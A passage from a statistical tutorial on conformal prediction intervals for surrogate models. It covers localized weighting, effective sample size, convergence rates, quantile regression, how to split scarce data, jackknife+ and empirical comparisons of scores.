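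The interval is infinite if the new input's share of the total weight exceeds α, because the weights of the finite scores then add up to less than 1−α. At a 90% target, the calibration samples therefore need a total weight of at least nine times the new input's weight. With a box kernel, this means nine samples within distance h, the same minimum as for a region. With a Gaussian kernel, nine samples are enough if they are all exactly at x, but it takes 15 if they are all at distance h.

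*Locally Valid and Discriminative Prediction Intervals for Deep Learning Models* (Lin, Trivedi and Sun, 2021) treats an infinite interval as the right result where data are scarce.

### Correcting for the broken symmetry

The rank argument doesn't apply to this threshold because it requires each of the n+1 samples to be equally likely to be the new one, and here the weights depend on which sample is new. Average coverage can therefore be too high or too low, and *Localized Conformal Prediction* (Guan, 2021) proves that it can be arbitrarily far below the target.

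For example, suppose a model has 1,000 input variables and is exact at the origin, where 20% of inputs lie. The other 80% are spread evenly over 1,000 points, each one unit along a different axis, where the model is always off by 1. Each outer point is at distance 1 from the origin and 1.41 from every other outer point, so a box kernel with h = 1.2 includes only samples at the origin and at that same point. With 1,000 calibration samples, an outer point has about 200 neighbours with error 0 and usually no more than two or three with error 1. Its threshold is therefore 0, so its interval misses the true value, and average coverage is 20%.

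Guan's correction changes the level at which to read off the weighted threshold. For each candidate value y at the new input:

1. Add (x, y) to the calibration samples, which makes n+1 samples with known scores.
2. For a trial level, compute a threshold for every one of these samples from its own neighbours, and count the samples whose score is within their threshold.
3. Find the lowest level at which at least a fraction 1−α of the n+1 samples pass.
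4. Keep y if the new sample passes at that level.

This procedure treats all n+1 samples alike, so the new one is as likely as any other to pass, and average coverage is at least 1−α. In the example, the level would rise from 90% to above 99.5%. Guan also gives a fast algorithm that avoids repeating the steps for every y.

Hore and Barber (2024) show in *Conformal prediction with local weights* that Guan's method is full conformal prediction with a different score, which is in effect each residual's percentile among the residuals at nearby inputs. An error of 40 hours might be at the 95th percentile under ordinary conditions and at the 50th under extreme ones.

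Hore and Barber's own method keeps the level at 1−α and instead moves the centre of the weights from x to a random nearby point x̃. It draws x̃ using the kernel as the probability density, weights the calibration samples and the new input by their closeness to x̃, and uses the resulting threshold at x.

The random draw restores the guarantee because, given x̃, the new input is distributed like an ordinary input picked with probability proportional to its kernel weight around x̃. The calibration samples have these same weights, so their weighted scores are a valid reference for the new score. Coverage is therefore at least 1−α for every x̃, and so also on average.

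| Version | Centre of the weights | Level | What holds for any distribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected | x | 1−α | A fresh sample from around x has a score of at most q(x) with probability at least 1−α |
| Guan | x | adjusted | Average coverage is at least 1−α |
| Hore and Barber | a random point near x | 1−α | Average coverage is at least 1−α, with a weaker bound for each region |

The uncorrected version, which Lin and colleagues use, has a useful guarantee for the neighbourhood of x that holds whatever the average coverage is. If an engineer ran one more simulation at an input drawn from around x according to the kernel weights, the surrogate's error there would be at most q(x) with 90% probability.

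For Hore and Barber's method with a box kernel of bandwidth h, coverage in a region is at least the target, 1−α, minus the share of the region's inputs within 2h of its edge. That share is small only if the region is much wider than the kernel's window. For example, if inputs are uniform, the region is a ball of radius 20h and the target is 90%, the guaranteed coverage is 80% with one input variable but only 49% with five, because more of a ball's volume is near its surface in higher dimensions. These are worst cases, and coverage will be closer to 90% if the model's errors are similar on both sides of the edge.

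Because the centre is random, the same input can get a different half-width each time. An engineer who compares half-widths with a tolerance could therefore accept a prediction on one run and reject it on the next. Redrawing until the interval is narrow enough would invalidate the guarantee. Guan's intervals don't vary in this way, but without assumptions on the data, they have no known coverage guarantee for regions.

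### Effective sample size and the number of input variables

The effective sample size measures how many calibration samples determine the threshold at x in practice. A common formula is the square of the summed weights divided by the sum of the squared weights. For the 22 weighted samples above, this gives 17²/14.5, or about 20. With a box kernel, the effective sample size is the number of samples in the window.

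Hore and Barber set the bandwidth in some experiments so that the effective sample size was 50. By the earlier Beta calculation, the coverage of a threshold from 50 samples has a standard deviation of about 4 percentage points.

The effective sample size can be large on average but tiny at some inputs. *Spectral Similarity Weights for Adaptive Conformal Prediction* (2026) reports effective sample sizes for a method that weights past forecasting errors by similarity. In one simulation the mean was 152, but a tenth of the test points had values below four. On a series of utilities data the median was 3.7, although each real series in the study had at least 207 calibration points. Even the largest of four residuals covers a new one only 80% of the time on average, so four residuals are too few for a 90% target. Users should therefore check the effective sample size at each input of interest.

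In d dimensions, the number of samples in a window of radius h is proportional to n·h^d. For example, if each input variable is uniform between 0 and 1, a window 0.2 wide along each axis contains 20% of the inputs in one dimension but only 0.032% (0.2^5) in five.

| Input variables d | Share of inputs in the window | Total for 9 local samples on average | Total for 50 local samples on average |
|---|---|---|---|
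| 1 | 20% | 45 | 250 |
| 2 | 4% | 225 | 1,250 |
| 3 | 0.8% | 1,125 | 6,250 |
| 5 | 0.032% | 28,125 | 156,250 |

Region-by-region calibration needs the same total number of samples if it cuts each axis into five equal parts, since five variables give 3,125 cells of 50 samples each. The advantage of localisation is that every input is in the middle of its own window, unless it is near the edge of the data. At a corner of the input range, only half of the window's width along each axis contains data. In five dimensions this leaves 1/32 of the window, so getting 50 local samples there would require 5 million in total. Extreme operating conditions are often in such corners.

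If the number of samples is fixed, the window has to grow instead. With 200 samples and five input variables, it must span 76% of each axis to contain 50 samples and 54% to contain even nine, so it is barely local in either case.

One solution is to measure closeness in fewer variables. *Is It Worth Collecting Additional Covariates?* (2026) weights calibration residuals by closeness in a chosen set of variables, which need not include every variable the model uses, and only the chosen ones count towards d. If temperature is the main cause of large errors, localising on temperature alone takes about 250 samples for a window covering a fifth of its range. The threshold at x is then an average over all values of the other variables, such as speed, so it cannot show that the model fails at high speed.

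The user can also learn a distance from data. Lin and colleagues use the trained network without its last layer to turn each input into a list of features, then fit a distance between these lists so that nearby samples have similar true values. Guan includes the difference in estimated spread, |σ̂(x) − σ̂(x′)|, in the distance, which makes two inputs close if the model is expected to do equally well at both. In both cases, the quality of the neighbourhoods depends on the distance, which the user should learn from samples outside the calibration set.

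### How fast the error at an input shrinks

No method can guarantee coverage at every input for every distribution, so any bound for a single input needs assumptions. In August 2026, Conrad, Isaev and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Marginal Validity*, proved such a bound for the random-centre method with a fixed score. With probability at least 1−δ over calibration sets, the difference between coverage at x and the target 1−α is at most a constant times

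h^β + √( log(4/δ) / (n·p_min·h^d) ) + log(4/δ) / (n·p_min·h^d).

The bound holds simultaneously for the particular random centre drawn and every x within distance h of it. The symbols have the following meanings.

- **h** is the bandwidth, the radius of the window.
- **β**, between 0 and 1, measures how smoothly the distribution of the scores changes with the input. Between two inputs at distance r, the probability of a score below any given value differs by at most a constant times r^β. With β = 1, halving the distance halves this limit.
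- **δ** is the accepted probability of drawing a calibration set for which the bound fails.
- **n** is the number of calibration samples, and **d** the number of input variables.
- **p_min** is the lowest density of inputs anywhere in their range. For uniform inputs between 0 and 1 it is 1. If the sparsest conditions have a tenth of that density, it takes ten times the data to get the same bound.

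The h^β term is the error from using samples at other inputs, where the scores have a different distribution. The square-root term is the error from having few samples in the window. The number of samples in the window is at least proportional to n·p_min·h^d. The last term is smaller than the square-root term once the window holds enough samples.

A wider window increases the first term and reduces the others, so the best bandwidth makes the two main terms about equal. Ignoring p_min and the logarithm, the calculation is:

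1. Set h^β = (n·h^d)^(−1/2).
2. Square both sides and rearrange to get h^(2β+d) = 1/n, so h = n^(−1/(2β+d)).
3. The error is then of order h^β = n^(−β/(2β+d)).

Halving this error takes 2^(2+d/β) times as much data. With β = 1, that is 8 times as much for one input variable, 32 for three and 128 for five. With β = 0.5, it is 16 times as much for one and 4,096 for five. Halving the spread of realised coverage with a single threshold takes four times as much data, however many input variables there are.

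The proof assumes that the samples are independent, the true values are bounded, and the kernel is zero outside the window. It also assumes that the input density is at least p_min everywhere in the input range, and that this range has no very thin corners. The smoothness condition rules out a sudden jump in the errors, such as at the onset of turbulence. Near such a jump, shrinking the window doesn't help until the window lies entirely on one side of it.

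The bound also requires the scores at any single input to have a bounded density. A surrogate of a deterministic simulation violates this, because its error at a given input is one fixed number. The bound doesn't apply to such a surrogate, but Hore and Barber's guarantee for regions still does.

The bound is also useless for choosing n. With the constants in the proof, a 90% target and δ = 5%, the theorem applies only when the window holds more than 600,000 calibration samples, even with the most favourable kernel. Real errors are much smaller than this suggests, and the result is useful for its exponent, which describes how fast the coverage error shrinks as n grows. Conrad and colleagues checked the exponent in simulations with one input variable. For β of 0.5, 0.75 and 1, they measured exponents of −0.285, −0.320 and −0.325, compared with theoretical values of −0.25, −0.30 and −0.333.

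Min, Peng and Zou (2026), in *A unified theory of conditional coverage in conformal prediction with applications*, had already derived the β = 1 rate for both Guan's method and the random-centre method. Their bound averages over calibration sets and random centres, while Conrad and colleagues' bound applies to most individual calibration sets. The two bounds differ in the same way as average and realised coverage.

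### Conformalised quantile regression

In *Conformalized Quantile Regression*, Romano, Patterson and Candès (2019) adapt the score, rather than the threshold, to each input. For a 90% target, the method works as follows.

1. On training data, fit two functions of the input: l(x) estimates the 5th percentile of the true value at x, and u(x) the 95th.
2. For each calibration sample, compute the score max(l(x) − y, y − u(x)).
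3. Take the k-th smallest score as the threshold q, as in plain split conformal prediction.
4. For a new input, report the interval from l(x) − q to u(x) + q.

Ordinary regression can fit percentiles if it uses an asymmetric penalty in place of the squared error. For the 95th percentile, the penalty is 0.95 for each unit the estimate is too low and 0.05 for each unit it is too high. Raising the estimate slightly reduces the total penalty by 0.95 per unit for every true value above it and increases it by 0.05 per unit for every one below. These changes cancel, and the total penalty is smallest, when 95% of the true values are below the estimate.

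The score is positive when the true value is outside the fitted range and negative when it is inside. If the fitted range is 940 to 1,080 hours, a lifetime of 1,100 has a score of 20 and a lifetime of 1,000 has a score of −60. With q = 12, the interval becomes 928 to 1,092. If the fitted ranges are generally too wide, q is negative and the intervals shrink.

As with studentised scores, the average guarantee holds however poor the fitted functions are, and q needs no extra calibration samples. Romano and colleagues also describe a version that corrects each end separately, which limits misses on each side to 5%. With the usual "+1" correction, keeping both ends finite then requires at least 19 calibration samples instead of nine.

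The method has a serious weakness for judging an existing model, because it doesn't use the trained model f. A narrow interval means that the quantile model can predict y well at x, but f may still be wrong there. When the interval contains the true value, f(x) is off by at most the distance to the farther end. With the interval from 928 to 1,092, a prediction of 1,000 hours is then off by at most 92 hours, and a prediction of 900 by at most 192. But this limit can be far larger than the typical error of f.

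The problem is worse for a deterministic simulation, because both percentiles at a given input equal the simulation's output. A perfect quantile model would therefore be a perfect surrogate, and the user should replace f with it.

The alternative is to keep f and fit quantiles to its residuals. In the simplest form, a function g(x) estimates the 90th percentile of |y − f(x)|. The score is |y − f(x)| − g(x), and the half-width is g(x) + q. The half-width describes the errors of f directly, and the user can compare it with a tolerance.

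The user can fit l and u on the original training set, if it is available, because training f doesn't change the true values. But fitting g requires held-out residuals, for the same reason that fitting a spread estimate does.

Unlike a spread estimate, a fitted percentile doesn't rely on errors having the same shape everywhere. In the earlier example of a surrogate that is almost exact for 85% of a region and off by 6.7 for the rest, the studentised half-width was 2.5. The 90th percentile is 6.7, so a good g would reveal the failures. But a percentile estimate is less precise. With normal errors, estimating the 90th percentile of the absolute error takes about 1.4 times as many samples as estimating the mean absolute deviation to the same relative accuracy.

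Adding q to g also corrects some errors less well than multiplying g by a constant. Suppose g is half its correct value everywhere, 0.82 in region A and 2.47 in region B. If the score were |y − f(x)| divided by g(x), a threshold of 2 would correct g exactly in both regions. Adding instead gives q = 1.54, with coverage of 98% in A and 82% in B. If g is too small by the same number of units everywhere, only adding corrects it exactly.

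Lin and colleagues object that conformalised quantile regression requires a new quantile model for every coverage level. One alternative is to learn the whole distribution of y at each input and score a sample by how far the percentile of its y value is from the 50th. The same fitted model then works for any coverage level.

### Why a well-learned score removes the h^β term

The h^β term exists because the correct threshold differs between x and its neighbours. Conrad and colleagues call a score pivotal if the same threshold gives coverage of exactly 1−α at every input. The quantile score is pivotal, with a threshold of zero, if l and u are the true percentiles. The studentised score is also pivotal if errors differ between inputs only in scale and both f and σ̂ are correct.

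With a pivotal score, distant samples are as informative about the threshold as nearby ones, so averaging over a wide window introduces no error. The bound then consists of the calibration terms plus the error in learning the score. Since a narrow window only reduces the effective sample size, the best window is as wide as possible, which gives plain split conformal prediction with all n samples. In Min and colleagues' comparison, the error at an input is of order n^(−1/2) plus the learning error, regardless of the number of input variables.

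The dimension also affects how much data is needed to learn the score. If the user assumes only that the percentiles change smoothly, a standard local estimator fitted to m samples has an error of order m^(−β/(2β+d)), up to a logarithmic factor. This is the same rate as before, with m in place of n, so halving the error in five dimensions still takes 128 times as much data when β = 1.

Moving the sample requirement into learning therefore helps only when a large training set is available for fitting l and u, or when the percentiles follow a simple pattern that a model with few coefficients can capture. If neither holds, the learned score will be far from pivotal, but weighting by closeness can correct some of the remaining differences. Guan's method works with quantile scores for this reason.

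Conditional calibration, a method by Gibbs and colleagues, can save samples when the threshold varies with the input x in a simple way. It fits the threshold as a function of x directly to the calibration scores, for example as a weighted sum of d₀ chosen functions such as temperature and speed. Min and colleagues bound its average coverage error across inputs by the sum of two terms. The first is of order (d₀/n)^(1/3), up to a logarithm, so halving it takes eight times as much data, even with five input variables. The second measures how badly the chosen functions fit the true threshold, and it doesn't shrink with more data. If the errors jump at a critical temperature but the fitted threshold is linear in temperature, coverage near the jump stays wrong.

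## How should scarce data be divided, and can samples be used twice?

Labelled samples are needed to train the model f, fit the spread estimate σ̂ and calibrate the threshold q. The standard approach is to use a separate set for each. If f is already trained and fixed, the remaining samples only need to be split between σ̂ and q. Someone who also trains f can either split the data three ways or choose a method that uses each sample more than once. These methods usually require retraining the model, and some have a weaker guarantee.

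### Dividing 100 spare samples

Suppose an engineer has a finished surrogate, 100 spare samples and a 90% target. The inputs fall equally often in the two regions of the earlier example, where the errors are normal with standard deviations of 1 and 3. The engineer estimates σ̂ in each region as the mean absolute residual, using half of the samples set aside for σ̂. Errors in σ̂ move the two regions' coverage in opposite directions, while an error in q moves both the same way. The table gives the approximate standard deviation of coverage in either region, in percentage points.

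| Samples for σ̂ | Samples for q | Due to σ̂ | Due to q | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 80 | 5.7 | 3.3 | 6.6 |
| 50 | 50 | 3.6 | 4.1 | 5.5 |
| 80 | 20 | 2.9 | 6.3 | 6.9 |

An even split is about the best, but the exact division hardly matters, because using anywhere from 40 to 60 samples for σ̂ gives a combined figure below 6 points.

σ̂ needs a larger share of the samples when it must be estimated for more regions. With five equally common regions, 50 samples give ten residuals per region, and σ̂ alone then contributes about 7 points. But q needs at least 29 samples for 95% confidence in 90% average coverage, so σ̂ can have at most 71. If σ̂ comes from the training residuals or from the disagreement of an ensemble, all 100 spare samples can go to q.

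### Dividing data between training and calibration

More training data make the model's errors smaller, and more calibration data make the threshold less variable. Yao, He and Gastpar (2025), in *Non-Asymptotic Analysis of Efficiency in Conformalized Regression*, study how both affect interval length. They compare the length with that of the ideal interval, which runs between the true α/2 and 1−α/2 percentiles at each input. With m training samples and n calibration samples, the expected difference is at most a constant times

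1/√m + 1/(α²m) + 1/√n + exp(−α²n).

The proof covers conformalised quantile regression with linear models and bounded outcomes. A similar result holds for plain absolute residuals if the spread is the same everywhere.

For moderate α and large samples, the two square-root terms dominate, so the training size m and the calibration size n should be of the same order. A shortage of training data matters more at stricter targets, because moving from a 90% to a 99% target makes the term 1/(α²m) a hundred times as large. When this term dominates the training error, balancing it against 1/√n gives n proportional to α⁴m², which is smaller than m. The paper prints α⁴m⁴, but this doesn't follow from its bound. At a 90% target, the theorem applies only with more than 80 calibration samples, even in the most favourable case.

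Yao and colleagues also varied the training share from 1% to 99% on a public dataset with 8,192 samples. For most values of α, the intervals were long only when the training share was very small or very large. Yao and colleagues recommend training and calibration sets of roughly similar size, with slightly more data for training.

Other experiments favour a smaller calibration share. Bellotti and Fang (2024), in *Investigating Data Usage for Inductive Conformal Predictors*, divided 13,900 samples in many ways, with 200 random splits for each. Their task was to classify forest cover into seven types, so smaller sets of possible labels correspond to narrower intervals in regression. Average coverage stayed close to the target however they divided the data. At high target levels, the label sets kept shrinking as the number of training samples rose to about 12,000. Set sizes became unstable with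 fewer than about 1,000 calibration samples. They suggest that about 2,000 calibration samples, or 14% of the total, may be enough.

Tassopoulou, Stamouli and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty-Calibrated Prediction of Randomly-Timed Biomarker Trajectories with Conformal Bands*, predict how the volumes of two brain structures change over time in 2,200 people. Each person counts as one sample, whose score is the largest studentised error over all their visits. They set aside a tenth of the people for testing and varied the share of the rest used for calibration from 1% to 30%, for five models and three target coverage levels. They chose 20%, or 414 people, as a compromise between reaching the target coverage and keeping the intervals narrow.

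They also report that coverage rose above the target as the calibration share grew. In theory, average coverage doesn't depend on this share, apart from rounding, once the calibration set is large enough to give a finite threshold. The trend may partly be noise, since they used only ten random splits. The smallest share, 1%, is about 20 people, but a 99% target requires at least 99 for a finite threshold.

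A calibration set that is large enough overall can be too small to set a separate threshold for each group. The study included 87 Asian participants, but only about 16 of them would be in the calibration set. At a 90% target, this group's threshold would be its largest calibration score.

These percentages come from studies with thousands of samples, and they don't transfer to a total of 100. A given coverage guarantee requires the same number of calibration samples however large the training set is, so the calibration share should be larger when data are scarce. With 100 samples, a 14% share provides only 14 for calibration, while 30 to 50 would allow 95% confidence in 90% coverage. If a model trained on the remaining samples is too poor to be useful, the engineer needs more data or a method that reuses samples.

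### Why training and calibration sets cannot simply overlap

Bellotti and Fang tested using some samples for both training and calibration. Of 2,000 samples, they put some in both the training and calibration sets and divided the rest equally between the two. As the overlap grew, the label sets became smaller, but coverage fell below the target. At most target levels, the shortfall was already visible with 250 shared samples, though at 99% it appeared only above 750.

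Coverage falls for the same reason it does with intervals built from training residuals. In another experiment, with much larger sets, an overlap of 250 samples did no noticeable harm, but Bellotti and Fang point out that such a small overlap also does little to improve the model.

### Full conformal prediction

Full conformal prediction can use every sample for both training and calibration because it also trains on the new sample. Given N labelled samples and a new input x, it trains the model on the N samples plus (x, y) for each candidate value y.

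1. Add (x, y) to the data and train the model on all N+1 samples.
2. Compute the absolute residual of every sample.
3. Keep y if its residual is no larger than the k-th smallest of the other N, where k = ⌈(N+1)(1−α)⌉.

The interval runs from the smallest to the largest value kept. When y is the true value, the model has trained on all N+1 samples in the same way, so the rank argument applies and average coverage is at least 1−α. This requires a training procedure that does not depend on the order of the samples.

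With 200 candidate values and 1,000 new inputs, the engineer would have to train the model 200,000 times. The method also fails for models flexible enough to fit any data exactly. Every residual is then zero for every candidate value, so the method keeps them all and the interval is infinite.

Least-squares regression allows a shortcut. *Conformal prediction for full and sparse polynomial chaos expansions* (Hatstatt, Zhu and Sudret, 2026) applies it to surrogates that express a simulation's output as a weighted sum of polynomials in the inputs. In such a model, each residual changes linearly with the candidate output y. An endpoint of the interval must be a value of y at which the new sample's residual equals one of the others, so only N values need checking. Simple matrix formulas give all the residuals without repeated training.

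### Jackknife+ and cross-validation+

The jackknife+, which Barber and colleagues introduced in 2021, replaces the many candidate values with N retrained models. For each sample i, it trains a model f₋ᵢ on all the other samples and computes the residual Rᵢ = |yᵢ − f₋ᵢ(xᵢ)|. At a new input x, the interval runs from the k-th largest of the N values f₋ᵢ(x) − Rᵢ to the k-th smallest of the N values f₋ᵢ(x) + Rᵢ, with k as above.

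Each sample's residual comes from a model trained without that sample, so overfitting doesn't shrink the residual. But average coverage is only guaranteed to be at least 1−2α, which is 80% when the target is 90%.

1. Include the new sample with its true value, which makes N+1 players. For each pair, train a model on all the samples except those two. The one with the larger residual wins.
2. If the true value lies outside the jackknife+ interval, the new sample has won at least (1−α)(N+1) of its N matches. With 19 labelled samples and a 90% target, this means at least 18 wins out of 19.
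3. The samples are exchangeable, so the new one is no more likely than any other to have so many wins. The probability of a miss is therefore at most the largest possible share of players with that many wins.

If one model had produced all the residuals, they would form a single ranking, and only the top two of the 20 players could have 18 wins or more, which would give the usual miss rate of 10%. In the tournament, each match has its own model, so A can beat B, B can beat C, and C can beat A. If these three also beat everyone else, each has 18 wins, and the bound on the miss rate rises to 3/20, or 15%.

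In general, suppose s players each lose fewer than α(N+1) matches. They play s(s−1)/2 matches among themselves, each with one loser, so they average (s−1)/2 losses in these matches. This average must be below α(N+1), so s can be almost 2α(N+1), which explains the factor of two.

Such circular results are unusual when removing one sample barely changes the model, and Hatstatt and colleagues note that coverage is usually close to 1−α in practice. A user who needs a 90% guarantee can set the target to 95%.

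Cross-validation+ retrains K models instead of N. It divides the data into K groups, trains a model for each group on the rest of the data, and uses that model in place of the jackknife+'s f₋ᵢ for every sample i in the group. Its coverage guarantee is again 1−2α, minus a correction of at most √(2/N). With 100 samples and ten groups, the correction is about 8 percentage points, so the guarantee at a 90% target falls from 80% to about 72%.

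### Out-of-bag residuals

A random forest can provide similar residuals without retraining. Each tree trains on a random draw, with replacement, from the training set, which leaves out about 37% of the samples. A sample's out-of-bag residual is the difference between its observed value and the average prediction of the trees that did not train on it.

The simplest method uses the random forest's out-of-bag residuals as calibration scores for the whole forest. This method has no exact coverage guarantee, because only some of the trees predict each training sample, while all of them predict a new one. An average over fewer trees is usually slightly less accurate, which tends to make the intervals a little too wide. Combining the out-of-bag predictions with the jackknife+ formula guarantees at least 1−2α coverage, provided the number of trees is drawn at random from a particular distribution.

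### Which methods can judge a frozen model

| Method | Extra training of f | Guaranteed average coverage | Usable with a frozen f? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Split conformal | none | 1−α | yes |
| Full conformal | once per candidate value and new input | 1−α | no |
| Jackknife+ | N times | 1−2α | no |
| Cross-validation+ | K times | 1−2α, minus a correction | no |
| Simple out-of-bag calibration | none | no exact guarantee | only a forest whose training draws are on record |

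Full conformal prediction, the jackknife+ and cross-validation+ assess a training procedure. Their intervals combine the predictions of many models, which may not include the one the engineer will use. A narrow interval shows that the procedure predicts well at that input, but a particular network trained with it may still be wrong there. An engineer who receives a finished surrogate without its training data and code cannot use these methods.

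Retraining f on all the data after calibration, including the calibration samples, will probably improve the model, but the split conformal guarantee doesn't carry over because the threshold was computed for the old model.

### Using calibration samples to fit the spread estimate

When f is frozen, the calibration samples can still be used twice, to estimate σ̂ and to compute q. The software example in an earlier section does this by estimating σ̂ from the nearest residuals in the calibration set. This requires excluding each sample from its own neighbours. Otherwise, a large residual inflates its own divisor, which makes the calibration scores too small. For example, if σ̂ averages five residuals, including the sample's own, and the errors are normal with the same spread everywhere, coverage at a 90% target is only about 83%, and collecting more calibration samples doesn't help.

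Leaving each sample out of its own average removes most of this bias, but the new sample is still treated differently from the calibration samples. Its σ̂ can use all n calibration residuals, whereas a calibration sample's σ̂ uses only the other n−1 and never includes the new sample's residual. *Adaptive Conformal Regression with Jackknife+ Rescaled Scores* (Deutschmann, Rigotti and Rodríguez Martínez, 2023) restores the symmetry by treating the samples in pairs.

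1. For each calibration sample i, estimate the spread at both xᵢ and the new input x from the other n−1 calibration samples.
2. Divide the residual of sample i by the estimate at xᵢ, then multiply by the estimate at x.
3. Take the k-th smallest of the n results as the half-width at x.

If sample i has a residual of 30 hours and an estimated spread of 20 hours, and the estimated spread at x is 10 hours, the result for that sample is 30 × 10/20 = 15 hours. The two samples in each pair now have the same role, so the tournament argument applies and average coverage is at least 1−2α. The method retrains only σ̂, which takes little compute when σ̂ is an average over neighbours.

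Deutschmann and colleagues compared this with studentised scores that take σ̂ from the training residuals, as Lei and colleagues do, and with the localised method of Lin and colleagues, all at a target coverage of 95%. They fitted one model to predict how fast the body clears a drug. With 60 calibration molecules, the average interval width was 190 for both their method and the training-residual method, and 220 for the localised method. The rank correlation between interval width and actual error was 0.37 for their method, 0.39 for the training-residual method and 0.1 for the localised method.

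Their method therefore had no advantage over using training residuals at the smallest sample size. It did better on an antibody dataset with 2,000 or more calibration samples, where the model had overfitted and its training residuals were misleading. The comparison doesn't include the simple alternative of fitting σ̂ on half the calibration samples, so it doesn't show how much reusing the samples helps.

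### How much reuse gains with small samples

In *Conformalized Regression for Continuous Bounded Outcomes*, Wu, Leisen and Rubio (2026) compared split and full conformal prediction on simulated proportions between 0 and 1, with three input variables and a 90% target. They repeated the simulation 10,000 times with 50 samples and 1,000 times with each larger sample size. These sample sizes include both training and calibration data. In the table, each model has the correct form for its data, and the model for uneven noise also estimates the spread.

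| Total samples | Constant noise: average width, split / full | Extra width of split | Uneven noise: average width, split / full | Extra width of split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.511 / 0.460 | 11% | 0.737 / 0.613 | 20% |
| 100 | 0.460 / 0.448 | 3% | 0.620 / 0.589 | 5% |
| 500 | 0.440 / 0.438 | 0.5% | 0.570 / 0.567 | 0.5% |
| 1,000 | 0.439 / 0.438 | 0.3% | 0.569 / 0.567 | 0.3% |

Reusing samples made a clear difference at 50 samples and almost none at 500 or more. At 50, the split intervals were wider partly because of rounding. They covered 92.4% of the true values, compared with 90% to 91% for the full intervals. An even split would leave 25 calibration samples, for which the rank formula gives average coverage of 24/26, or 92.3%.

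In the same simulations, learning a spread estimate from too few samples made the intervals wider. With uneven noise and 50 samples, split intervals that used a spread estimate were 13% wider on average than those that ignored the uneven noise. With 100 samples they were 4% wider, and with 500 they were 1% narrower. Under full conformal prediction, which uses all the data for every purpose, the estimate added 3% to the width at 50 samples.

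Hatstatt and colleagues measured the gain in terms of calibration samples. They trained polynomial surrogates on 200 simulations of two standard test functions, one with three inputs and one with eight, and repeated this 100 times. In both cases, coverage under full conformal prediction varied about as much as it would under split conformal prediction with 200 calibration samples on top of the 200 training samples. The functions were smooth and the least-squares fits were stable, with about four samples per coefficient, so a neural network might gain less. They did not test split conformal prediction with the same 200 simulations divided between training and calibration.

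The jackknife+ also reached the target coverage. Its intervals were slightly wider on average than those of full conformal prediction but had nearly the same width at every input, so they would be little use for ranking regions by reliability. The full conformal widths varied much more. In least squares, a candidate value pulls the fitted curve towards itself most strongly at inputs far from the rest of the data, which widens the interval there. These widths reflect how isolated an input is, so they can be narrow in a region with plenty of data even if the polynomial fits badly there.

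With only 40 simulations, Hatstatt and colleagues used sparse surrogates, in which an algorithm selects a few useful polynomial terms. They first selected the terms once, from all 40 samples, and applied the least-squares shortcuts to those terms. Average coverage under full conformal prediction fell well below the target because the selection had used the 40 samples but not the new one. Coverage recovered when they repeated the selection in every refit. Any other step that uses the labels, such as choosing input variables or tuning a network, also needs to be repeated in every refit. If an engineer tunes a network on all the data and then retrains only its weights for the jackknife+, the guarantee no longer holds.

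## Which method does best when data are scarce?

No method does best in every comparison. In one experiment that measured coverage by region with fewer than 100 calibration samples, studentised scores and region-by-region calibration both came close to the target in the hardest region. Using a single interval width everywhere fell well short there, as did conformalised quantile regression. In other small-data experiments, however, studentised scores produced enormous intervals in a few unlucky runs.

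### Three scores on 100 to 1,000 samples

Kato, Tax and Loog (2024), in *Inductive Conformal Prediction under Data Scarcity*, compared absolute residuals, studentised scores and quantile scores on datasets of 100 to 1,000 samples. On simulated data, they used 20% of the samples (20 to 200) for calibration. On three real datasets, they set aside a fifth of the samples for testing and used 20% of the rest (16 to 160) for calibration. They ran every combination 100 times, at target coverage levels of 80%, 90%, 95% and 99%.

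Kato and colleagues paired the absolute and studentised scores with a small neural network and with a Gaussian process, a model that predicts a value together with a standard deviation. The quantile scores always used boosted decision trees, so a difference between those and the other scores may come from the model. They did little tuning, because users often don't tune their models either. To estimate the spread, they refitted each model to the logarithms of its absolute training residuals. This needs no extra samples, but they added no stabilising constant.

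Average coverage met or nearly met the target with every score. Kato and colleagues also looked for the dataset size at which coverage settles, defined as the point where its average distance from the target changes by less than 0.1 percentage points from one size to the next. This size was similar for all scores, and was about 800 in their example with uneven noise and a 90% target. That fits the theory, in which the spread of realised coverage depends only on the number of calibration samples. Coverage can still be inaccurate after it settles. A dataset of 800 has 160 calibration samples, which gives realised coverage a standard deviation of 2.4 percentage points.

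The widths differed much more. The table shows mean widths at a 90% target for simulated data with one input variable, averaged over the ten dataset sizes. The data in the last column come from Romano and colleagues' paper on quantile scores and have skewed counts and rare, very large outliers.

| Score and model | Even noise | Uneven noise | Skewed noise | Counts with outliers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
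| Absolute, neural network | 1.03 | 4.07 | 1.46 | 3.43 |
| Studentised, neural network | 1.12 | 3.95 | 2.07 | 4.33 |
| Absolute, Gaussian process | 1.04 | 4.10 | 1.51 | 3.13 |
| Studentised, Gaussian process | 1.05 | 3.55 | 1.55 | 3.24 |
| Quantile, boosted trees | 2.19 | 4.17 | 2.62 | 2.58 |

Studentising helped the Gaussian process when the noise was uneven. The gain was larger at a 95% target, where the mean width fell from 5.69 to 4.50. At that target, the gain fell to 6% with two input variables and about zero with five or eight, probably because the spread is harder to learn in more dimensions. Quantile scores gave the widest intervals in the first three columns, mainly because of the smallest datasets, and the narrowest in the last column.

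### Runs that exploded

With 100 samples, a 95% target and uneven noise, the studentised neural network's intervals had a mean width of 110, although the true values span only about 13 units apart from noise. Excluding the 11% of runs that Kato and colleagues classed as outliers reduced the mean width to 5.1. The mean of 110 had a standard error of 91. If that describes the variation between the 100 runs, at least one run must have had intervals more than 7,000 wide, enough to account for most of the mean.

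These runs also distort the averages over dataset sizes. At this target and noise type, the studentised network's intervals had an average width of 15.2 over all ten sizes, against 5.7 for the plain network. Leaving out the 100-sample datasets reduces the studentised average to 4.6, which is narrower than the plain network's. A studentised score can therefore give narrower intervals on most datasets but much wider ones on a few.

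These failures were most common with small datasets. With even noise, 9% of the runs at 100 samples were outliers. But the studentised Gaussian process also failed this way in 1% to 5% of runs with 800 or 900 samples, when the data had skewed noise and five or eight inputs and the target was 99%.

Kato and colleagues blame the difficulty of predicting residuals from limited data. Predicting their logarithms makes this worse, because an error of 5 in the logarithm changes the spread estimate by a factor of 148. A stabilising constant would help when estimates are near zero, but not when they are far too large at a new input.

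They advise repeating the experiment if resources allow, because two outliers in a row were rare. With a single calibration set, it is safer to inspect σ̂ before calibration. If its values on unlabelled inputs differ by a factor of thousands, the user can replace it before looking at any calibration scores, so the guarantee still holds.

### Real data, and a problem with the 99% widths

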